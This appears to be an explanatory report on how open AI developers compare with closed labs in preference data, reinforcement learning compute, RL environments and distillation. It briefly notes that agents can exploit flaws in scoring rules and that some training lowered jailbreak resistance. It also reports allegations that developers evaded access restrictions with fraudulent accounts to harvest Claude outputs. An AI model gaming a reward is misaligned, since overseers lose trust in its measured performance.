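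Nobody has published an experiment that varies quantity, expertise and freshness separately. But freshness is the hardest of the three for an open project to get from public data, because no existing dataset can contain judgements on a model that is still in training. The project would have to commission new judgements. At the $45 wage used above, with one person spending 15 minutes on each, 1.4 million new comparisons would cost about $24 million.

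## Can AI-labelled data replace human annotators?

For general chat and summarising, AI labels can replace the human labels available to open projects at roughly a hundredth of the price. AI-labelled pairs also raise scores in maths and coding. The evidence on safety is mixed, and the main experiments don't cover specialist fields such as law and medicine.

### Preference data without people

AI labelling goes back to at least 2022, when Anthropic trained an assistant on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) credits that work with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Open projects now often leave people out altogether. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe how Ai2 made the preference data for Tülu 3:

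1. Collect prompts. Ai2 started with about 271,000.
2. Sample answers. Several models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answer each prompt.
3. Score the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o acts as the judge and rates each one.
4. Form pairs. The highest-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" one, and a lower-scoring answer becomes the "rejected" one.
5. Train on the pairs. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

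GPT-4o's labels cost about $10,000. At the earlier estimate of $67.50 per human comparison, the same number would cost about $18 million.

### Human and AI labels at the same price

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI the same labelling budget, whereas earlier comparisons usually gave them the same number of examples. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. A small Tülu 3 model wrote the AI-labelled conversations, with two candidate answers for each. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B picked the better answer by majority vote over 32 judgements of each pair, with the answers in random order.

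Each AI-labelled pair cost about one cent for helpful conversation and two cents for summaries. The researchers assumed a human label cost $1.30 per pair, based on an earlier crowdwork project. At these prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 AI-labelled conversation pairs.

On helpfulness, AI-labelled data did at least as well as every human dataset at every budget up to $1,000. Human data beat the best AI-labelled result only at $13,000, the price of 10,000 comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, human data remained behind even at $13,000. The Llama model's summaries beat a reference summary 59% of the time after training on that data, compared with 72% after training on AI-labelled data.

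More AI-labelled data didn't always help. Olmo 3's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources almost always gave a worse average result than spending it all on the better one.

The assumed price of $1.30 is probably far too low for HelpSteer3, so AI labels may have an even larger cost advantage than the experiment suggests.

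But the experiment doesn't show that the AI labels were more accurate. The datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the AI-labelled data may have done better because its answers were better examples to imitate. The human datasets are also public, and the one based on Reddit votes left all three models worse than before training. Doing better than that dataset is little evidence of how AI labels compare with the fresh expert labels that closed labs buy.

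Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, picked the winners used to calculate the win rates. Two of the researchers checked its choices by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the model agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 60% of the time. The model therefore agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, although with only 50 comparisons, each figure could be off by more than ten percentage points.

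### Sending only some examples to people

An open project with a small budget could save human annotators for the examples where they matter most. Miranda and colleagues' hybrid method tries to find those examples. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) explains that the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then sends examples to people or to an AI according to the best predicted mixture. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models directly and used them to pick the best of several answers. They did not test whether the gains carry over to an assistant trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

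A simpler rule is to assign human raters according to how strongly an AI judge favours one answer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that human raters agreed with each other more when AI ratings clearly separated two responses. A project could therefore use few human raters on the clear cases and more on the ambiguous ones.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies a hybrid method on a much larger scale, to 40 million preference pairs from public sources. In the first stage, people label a small "gold" set, and language models label a larger "silver" set. A reward model trains on the silver labels and takes a test on the gold ones. The pipeline then looks for unlabelled pairs similar to those the reward model found difficult. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the human-preferred answer, the number of similar pairs it fetches is

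k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise

A wrong prediction adds eight new pairs, while a correct one made with 90% confidence adds one. Several strong language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage uses no human annotators. The reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified labels help select from the remaining millions of pairs, and language models relabel doubtful cases. The Skywork team kept 26 million pairs in all. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the team's comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

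Even the gold labels are not purely human, because annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants as long as they made the final decision. Reward model benchmarks are also an imperfect guide. The Skywork team found that raising a model's score on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, from about 80 to over 90 often didn't improve its scores on other benchmarks.

### Learning from two weak answers

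Geng and colleagues found that an open project may not need a strong judge or strong answers. They call the idea delta learning because the model learns from the difference, or delta, between two answers.

In one test in *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) began with a Tülu 3 model that scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They collected answers from two weaker Llama models, which scored 75.7% and 44.4%. Fine-tuning Tülu on the better Llama's answers lowered its score to 70.3%. Training Tülu with DPO to prefer the better Llama's answers over the worse one's raised its score to 81.5%.

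A simpler experiment shows why this can happen. A Llama model normally wrote about six bold headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote about four. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81. The model had learned to copy the number three during SFT, but during DPO it had learned that more headings were better.

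The mathematics is easiest to see in a simple classifier, where a list of numbers (a vector) represents each model. Let θ_c be the better teacher and θ_r the worse one, both scaled to length one. On average, training on their paired answers moves the student in the direction

θ_c − θ_r

Let α_c and α_r measure how closely each teacher's direction matches that of a perfect classifier, where 1 is an exact match. The student's movement towards the perfect classifier is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better. In this set-up, a teacher that is right 70% of the time has an α of about 0.59, and one that is right 60% of the time has an α of about 0.31. The difference is 0.28, so the pair can improve a student that is already right 80% of the time. The teachers' mistakes also move the student sideways, but when the vectors have thousands of entries, this movement rarely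 lines up with the student's own mistakes.

Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data with answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, always labelling the larger model's answer as better. The resulting model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for Ai2's version and 57.2 before preference training. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time.

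Training on preference pairs can improve a model even when both answers are wrong. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with a model that scored about 71.1% on maths. Training it on pairs with a correct answer chosen over an incorrect one raised its score to 73.0%, while training it on pairs of incorrect answers raised it to 71.9%.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained a small OLMo 2 model on Ai2's original preference data, which uses many models and an AI judge, and its average score rose by 4.8 points. When they replaced the answers in that data with ones from a single pair of models, training lowered the average score by 0.1 points.

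They argue that the student learns to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of which answer is better. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a fraction p_c of its answers, and the smaller model uses it in a fraction p_r. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess the chosen answer with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the fractions are 80% and 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected maths answers.

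Length may explain part of the disagreement. The chosen answer was longer 82% of the time in Curci and colleagues' main dataset, whereas the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average. But Curci and colleagues' OLMo pairs also gave poor results, even though the chosen answers in those pairs were not usually longer. Drawing answers from nine models instead of two improved the average for three of the four students, but the average remained well below the result with judged data.

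Ai2 used both methods for Olmo 3. Its results for a version with 7 billion parameters show that better answers and a better judge are not enough on their own:

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Large-model answers over small-model answers, no judge | 57.6 |
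| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 |

Ai2 thinks the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Adding worse answers restored the contrast.

### Rewards for tasks with no automatic check

With a rubric, a language model can judge an answer one point at a time. In a simple version, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

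where each *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for advising emergency care, two for asking about other symptoms and one for plain language. An answer that does the first and last earns 6/8, or 0.75. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct.

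Either people or a model can write the rubrics. In *RightDiff*, an AI teacher lists the differences between two answers, writes a rubric without seeing the answers, judges each criterion and then picks a winner. Rubrics can also improve training where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which mixing rubric rewards with verifiable ones worked better than using either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in maths solutions that a check of the final answer would miss.

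With self-judged rewards, the model being trained scores its own answers. This removes the need for a separate judge, but if the model has learned a false claim, it may both make the claim and score it highly. A separate judge is less likely to make exactly the same mistakes. Ai2 used a separate judge to score chat during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Training on precise instructions alone had lowered chat quality, but a mixture that included the judge's scores preserved it.

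### Errors that repeat across a dataset

Human annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas an AI judge can make the same mistake in every pair. Banerjee and colleagues' labelling judge gave the majority answer in 91.9% of its votes on helpfulness, but repeated votes reduce only random error, not consistent bias. Using judges from several model families, as the Skywork team did, should help where their biases differ.

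Measuring the bias in AI labels requires at least some human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that people do. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often don't represent any real preference. The paper suggests checking whether each annotator answers consistently.

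The best-known bias of AI judges is a preference for long answers. In about a fifth of Ai2's unfiltered GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat data. This lowered some maths scores at first, but after reinforcement learning the model did better than one trained without the limit.

Some errors get through because nobody reads the data. Geng and Lambert report that, during the move from research to Olmo 3, some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. RightDiff discards a judgement if the AI teacher misquotes an answer or contradicts the original label, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescores public preference data with a reward model. But a reward model may have learned the same errors from similar data. Ai2 still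 had people try out its candidate models before choosing the final one.

### Which tasks still need people?

The case for replacing annotators is strongest in general chat and summarising, where Banerjee and colleagues compared AI labels directly with human ones. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a frontier model whose answers are already too good for its judge to rank reliably.

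In maths and coding, programs can check many answers, and preference data supplements those checks. Results from Ai2 and from Geng and colleagues show that AI-made preference pairs raise scores in these areas, but neither team compared the pairs with human-labelled ones.

There is less evidence about agent tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the labels were right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agent tasks, compared with about 66% on reasoning. But at most 24% of answer pairs could be checked this way, and one pair of search models lowered a stronger model's score by 1.3 points.

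Labels based on model size work poorly for safety, because a larger model isn't always safer. Qwen 2.5's 3-billion-parameter model was easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests, than the 1.5-billion one. After Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 to prefer the larger model's answers, its average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Ai2's GPT-judged data instead lowered the score to 79.1, so a strong judge didn't prevent the drop. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which were nearly the same in both datasets, were partly to blame.

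In law and medicine, an AI judge may miss errors that a specialist would notice, though rubrics written by specialists could help. To test whether AI labels are good enough in these fields, researchers would need to have specialists and an AI judge label the same answers, then train one copy of a model on each set of labels.

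## How much more reinforcement learning do closed labs run?

Closed labs probably use several times as much computing for reinforcement learning (RL) as the leading open developers do, but a rough estimate from public figures ranges from 3 to 50 times. The difference in spending on experiments, which labs use to decide what to train on and how, may be just as large. Neither ratio translates directly into a gap between finished models, because each extra unit of RL computing tends to improve a model less than the one before.

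### Why RL is expensive

To learn from one token, a model needs about six arithmetic operations per active parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token, which in many recent models are a small fraction of the total. Pretraining therefore takes roughly

C_pretraining = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. DeepSeek published both numbers for V4-Pro in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

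In RL, the model also has to write the text it learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes the usual six, so

C_RL = 8 × N × U × P × G × L

where U is the number of updates to the weights, P the number of problems per update, G the number of attempts at each problem and L the number of tokens per attempt. The formula leaves out the cost of any model that judges the attempts, and the extra work of handling very long texts.

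A hypothetical run on a model the size of V4-Pro might have 4,000 updates, with 1,000 problems per update, 16 attempts at each problem and 30,000 tokens per attempt. The model would make 64 million attempts, and the run would take 7.5 × 10²³ operations, or about 8% of pretraining compute.

The bill would be higher than 8%, because GPUs work less efficiently while a model is generating. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a GPU can process thousands of its tokens at once. During generation, the model writes each attempt one token at a time, and for every token the GPU has to fetch the weights from memory to do relatively little arithmetic. Some attempts also take much longer than others, and agents have to wait for their tools.

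Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, convert operations into GPU hours:

GPU hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. They assume it is 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. The table uses the midpoints, along with their figures for Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

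| | V4-Pro's pretraining | Invented RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 33 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| Operations | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²³ |
| Assumed utilisation | 25% | 12.5% |
| GPU hours | 10.9 million | 1.7 million |
| Cost at $2.25 per GPU hour | $25 million | $3.8 million |

The RL run takes 8% as many operations as pretraining but 16% as many GPU hours. The 16% may be too low, because Denain and Wu use a range of 1% to 10% for RL utilisation in an appendix, and at 5% utilisation the run would take 39% as many GPU hours. A statement that a lab spent some percentage of its compute on RL can therefore mean very different things, depending on whether it refers to operations or money.

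Developers put a lot of work into making generation more efficient. DeepSeek stores many of V4's weights in a compressed 4-bit form during RL, so the GPUs have less data to fetch. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an add-on component that speeds up generation and keeps training alongside the main model, so that it stays useful as the model changes. DeepSeek also generates attempts in large batches and uses each batch for several updates. By the last of those updates, the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can make training unstable. To counter this, DeepSeek ignores below-average attempts that the current model would be much less likely to make than the version that generated them.

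### What have developers disclosed?

DeepSeek has published more than most labs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, of which post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2%. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that cost is the 2.664 million hours it took to pretrain V3, the new budget was at least 266,000 hours, over 50 times the old one. But the comparison exaggerates the growth, because V3 learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours probably don't include training those models.

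DeepSeek also named too little post-training compute as one of three reasons open models trailed closed ones on complex tasks. This was an inference, because DeepSeek couldn't see the closed labs' budgets, but it did know how little open developers had been spending.

V4's RL is harder to measure. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding, each with SFT and then RL. It then merged more than ten of them into one model. The merged model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives to each possible next token. This step replaced V3.2's final round of RL. Counting only the last stage would therefore miss all of V4's RL, which may add up to a great deal across the specialists.

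In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had generally been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same points on the same day and added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 10²⁶ limit covers RL as well as pretraining, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

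One of those readers, Vladimir Nesov, had earlier guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below the limit, which would make the earlier guess at least three times too high. The word "most" allows exceptions, and Nesov suspects the larger Fable and Mythos models are among them.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
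| DeepSeek-V3, post-training | 5,000 GPU hours, 0.2% of the total | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, post-training | Over 10% of the cost of pretraining | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations | Inferred from its size and data |
| DeepSeek-R1, all training | 4 × 10²⁴ operations | Inferred by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's o1, all training | 4 × 10²⁵ operations | Inferred by Epoch AI, speculative |
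| Most 2026 Claude models, all training | Under 10²⁶ operations | Disclosed |

The R1 and o1 figures, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), suggest that OpenAI used ten times as much compute as DeepSeek to build a comparable reasoning model. But the o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training used relatively little compute. The tenfold difference is therefore mostly a difference in pretraining compute, and it can't show which company ran more RL.

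The table doesn't give the RL compute of any current closed model, so comparing one with V4-Pro takes some guesswork. If V4-Pro's RL took a tenth as many operations as its pretraining, it took about 10²⁴. A Claude model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in all, 10% of them for RL, would have used about three times as many RL operations as V4-Pro. One trained with 10²⁶, half of them for RL, would have used about 50 times as many. Both sets of numbers are compatible with what Kaplan disclosed, and a model above the limit could have used even more.

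### What does extra RL buy?

Kaplan's post also contains some evidence that post-training gains can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The similar losses suggest that the three Sonnet models had equally good bases, so most of their ten-point gain probably came from post-training. That gain could have come from more RL compute, better tasks or better algorithms, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms.

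Scaling studies vary the amount of compute directly. Khatri and colleagues found that, for a given model, performance follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute increases, and eventually levels off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, approximate the part of the curve below the plateau with a straight line:

R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

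The relationship is R = R_ref + B log10(C/C_ref), where R is the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, C is the RL compute, and R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Every tenfold increase in RL compute therefore adds B to the score. If B were five percentage points, a lab with 3 times its rival's RL compute would score 2.4 points higher, and a lab with 50 times would score 8.5 points higher. The uncertainty about how much RL closed labs run is therefore less serious than it looks, as long as this relationship holds.

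Shen and colleagues used chess because varying both pretraining and RL would cost too much with large language models. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it got every move in a puzzle right.

The models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL, and they also tended to have a larger B. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on maths, showed the same pattern. A lab with a stronger base would then get more from each extra unit of RL, a positive interaction between base and recipe.

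The researchers then used their fitted formulas to estimate how a developer should divide a fixed budget. They simulated 13 model sizes with 260 budgets each, trying 400 ways of splitting every budget. The best share of operations to devote to RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If RL hardware is half as efficient, as in the table of GPU hours above, 28% of the operations would take about 44% of the GPU hours.

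If the best share of compute to spend on RL rises with the total budget, the difference in RL between rich and poor labs would be wider than the difference in their budgets. A lab with ten times another's budget would run 14 times as much RL if the best shares were 28% and 20%. But the simulated budgets stop at 10²¹ operations, about a ten-thousandth of V4-Pro's pretraining, and chess has far fewer possible moves than language has sentences, so the direction of the trend is more believable than the percentages. The best share also rose with the total budget in real training runs, from 5% to 32% for a chess model with 20 million parameters.

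The answer also depends on what counts as success. When Shen and colleagues gave the larger models 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted any success, RL hardly helped, and more pretraining was often a better use of the compute. RL mainly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, though on hard puzzles it sometimes led them to good moves that had been very unlikely before. Reliability matters a lot for an agent that has to get a long series of steps right.

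### The market for RL environments

A lab can't use more RL compute without enough good tasks, and for agents these come from RL environments. Each environment's scoring rule has to be right, because an agent can learn to exploit any mistake in it.

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on more than 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts that it generated itself. Those numbers aren't directly comparable with Amazon's roughly 8,000 agent tasks for Rufus-Air, because one environment can hold many tasks, and the counts don't measure difficulty or the quality of the checks. For tasks that no program can check, V4 judges its own attempts against rubrics, and DeepSeek also uses RL to train it as a judge. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations.

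Generating tasks automatically is attractive because paying people to write them can cost far more than the computing. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 attempts at each of V3.2's 85,000 prompts would cost about $60,000, or 72 cents per prompt. Paying a specialist $45 for an hour spent writing one task would cost more than 60 times as much. The difference would be smaller for long agent tasks, since an attempt can use far more than 30,000 tokens and needs its own simulated computer.

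Labs also buy environments from outside companies. Lambert, the Ai2 researcher, argues that the frontier labs buy them first and fast followers buy them later at a discount. Shao heard that specialised datasets are similarly discounted, to a tenth or a twentieth of the original price. If environments are discounted as much, a collection that cost an American lab $20 million would cost a follower $1 million to $2 million.

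The discount makes sense because an environment becomes less useful to its first buyer as the buyer's model improves. Once the model succeeds at every attempt, it has nothing left to learn from the task. A follower's weaker model may still fail half the time, which makes the same task close to ideal for training it. But followers can't buy the environments a closed lab builds for itself, and they still have to pay to run the ones they buy. Training on a stronger model's outputs doesn't remove that cost either. Epoch AI, drawing on Lambert, expects labs with less compute to also need their own environments and large-scale RL.

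### Experiments behind the final run

The run that produces a released model is the last of many. Before it, a lab tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. For post-training, the experiments help the lab decide which tasks to mix, how to set the rewards and when to stop training.

Denain and Wu estimated how much MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI spent on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figure for OpenAI is an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

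| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Everything else (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

On these figures, OpenAI spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs, but 24 times as much on everything else. It spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 41 times as much on everything else. Comparing only the training compute of released models would therefore understate OpenAI's advantage. But the figures measure spending, and experiments use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, so the difference in useful computing may be smaller. The figures also combine pretraining and post-training research.

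Anthropic seems to have a similar advantage. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined. At Denain and Wu's prices, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $250 million for pure pretraining and $500 million for pure RL. That is 3% to 6% of the $8.9 billion compute bill that Anthropic disclosed for the first half of 2026. The bill also paid for serving customers, and Anthropic released several models in that period, but the remainder could still cover a very large experimental budget.

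More experiments don't produce progress in proportion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same labour, a lab with ten times the compute would progress 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so this figure illustrates diminishing returns and doesn't estimate Anthropic's lead. Compute and labour also depend on each other, because researchers need compute to test which ideas work. Tadepalli applies this to METR's finding that AI itself accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. When researchers become more productive, their lab has a reason to buy more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half after allowing for this.

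Experimental results are also valuable to competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### Why followers may need fewer experiments

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failures. Suppose a closed lab tests 20 ideas at $10 million each and finds two that work. It has spent $200 million, but a follower that knew which two worked could test them for $20 million. The follower might learn this from a paper, a rumour, a new employee or the behaviour of the leader's model. Even knowing that something is possible can help. Epoch AI's examples include the labs that built reasoning models within months of o1, and a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold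 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

If followers save a lot this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Leaving out their training lowers it to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the compute used to research them. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. It covers only three companies, and the margins of error are wide.

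Copying takes time as well. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving its models. An advance in RL may spread faster than one in pretraining, because a follower can apply it to a base model it already has. The RL run behind Olmo 3.1, for example, took about 28 days.

Closed labs can copy open developers too, often more easily, because open developers publish their methods. DeepSeek, for example, found a cause of instability when training models that send each token through only some of their weights. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them could choose different weights for the same token, so training adjusted weights that hadn't produced the attempt. DeepSeek now records which weights were used during generation and uses the same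 ones in training, a fix it describes as crucial. Finding the problem may have taken many failed runs, but DeepSeek explains the solution in one paragraph. That saves other open developers money, but it doesn't necessarily help them catch up, because OpenAI and Anthropic can read it too. Even if copying helps followers more than leaders, Epoch AI doubts the advantage is enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

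## How much of open models' performance comes from closed models?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of any leading open model's performance comes from closed models. Small experiments show that training a weak model on a closed model's written reasoning can improve it a great deal, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have collected such material from Claude on a huge scale. Those developers have therefore probably benefited. But they also run a lot of reinforcement learning, which can teach many of the same skills, so the amount of text they collected is a poor guide to how much it helped.

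### Four ways to borrow

In the strict sense, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible next token. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* contrasts this with today's looser usage, which covers any training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Closed models' interfaces don't reveal enough for the strict kind, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* An open developer can still borrow in four ways:

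- It can use SFT to imitate a closed model's answers.
- It can imitate the closed model's reasoning, or transcripts of the steps it took as an agent. These show how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.
- It can use the closed model as a judge, as Ai2 did when GPT-4o scored answers for Tülu 3.
- It can learn from an open model that had itself learned from a closed one.

A closed model's influence is hardest to trace when it passes through an open model. Thinking Machines, an American lab, pretrained its Inkling model independently but began SFT with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. If Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs, Inkling may have picked up some of Claude's abilities even if Thinking Machines never used Claude. Sequoia points out that training on Kimi's outputs was legal,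 whereas the equivalent use of GPT or Claude outputs is prohibited.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts at imitation were disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in targeted tests, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

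The examples in such datasets used to be short. According to RLHF Book, Stanford Alpaca, a well-known dataset from 2023, had about 190 tokens per prompt, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had about 8,300. The extra text is mostly reasoning, so the student model can train on each step between the question and the answer.

This kind of training worked much better. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1. According to Epoch AI, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a maths competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself, while the smallest version, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens can be enough for this kind of training. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models may do well on a chosen set of benchmarks and worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. The 2023 finding therefore still partly holds,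 since distilled models improve most at whatever their training examples cover, but those examples can evidently cover multi-step reasoning.

R1's weights are open. The closest published test with closed teachers is in *The Distillation Game* (2026), which compares copies of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, after different training:

| Training data | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder problems) |
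|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The closed models' reasoning raised scores by about 50 points more than final answers alone on school maths, but by only one to five points more on the harder problems.

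The table shows that training on written reasoning helps, but not how much of the gain depends on that reasoning coming from a closed model. A base model that solves under 1% of school maths problems has probably not learned to write out its working, and an open model could teach it that too. To isolate the closed models' contribution, the table would need another row for the same student trained on an open model's reasoning.

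### What have the closed labs alleged?

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025 of using its models' outputs to train R1. DeepSeek's researchers denied this while *Nature* was reviewing their paper, saying that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples but that its base model had learned from web pages that could include AI-generated text. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs.

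The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. Anthropic has since made larger claims about Alibaba. The exchange counts below come from Anthropic, and the token counts are inferred from them using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

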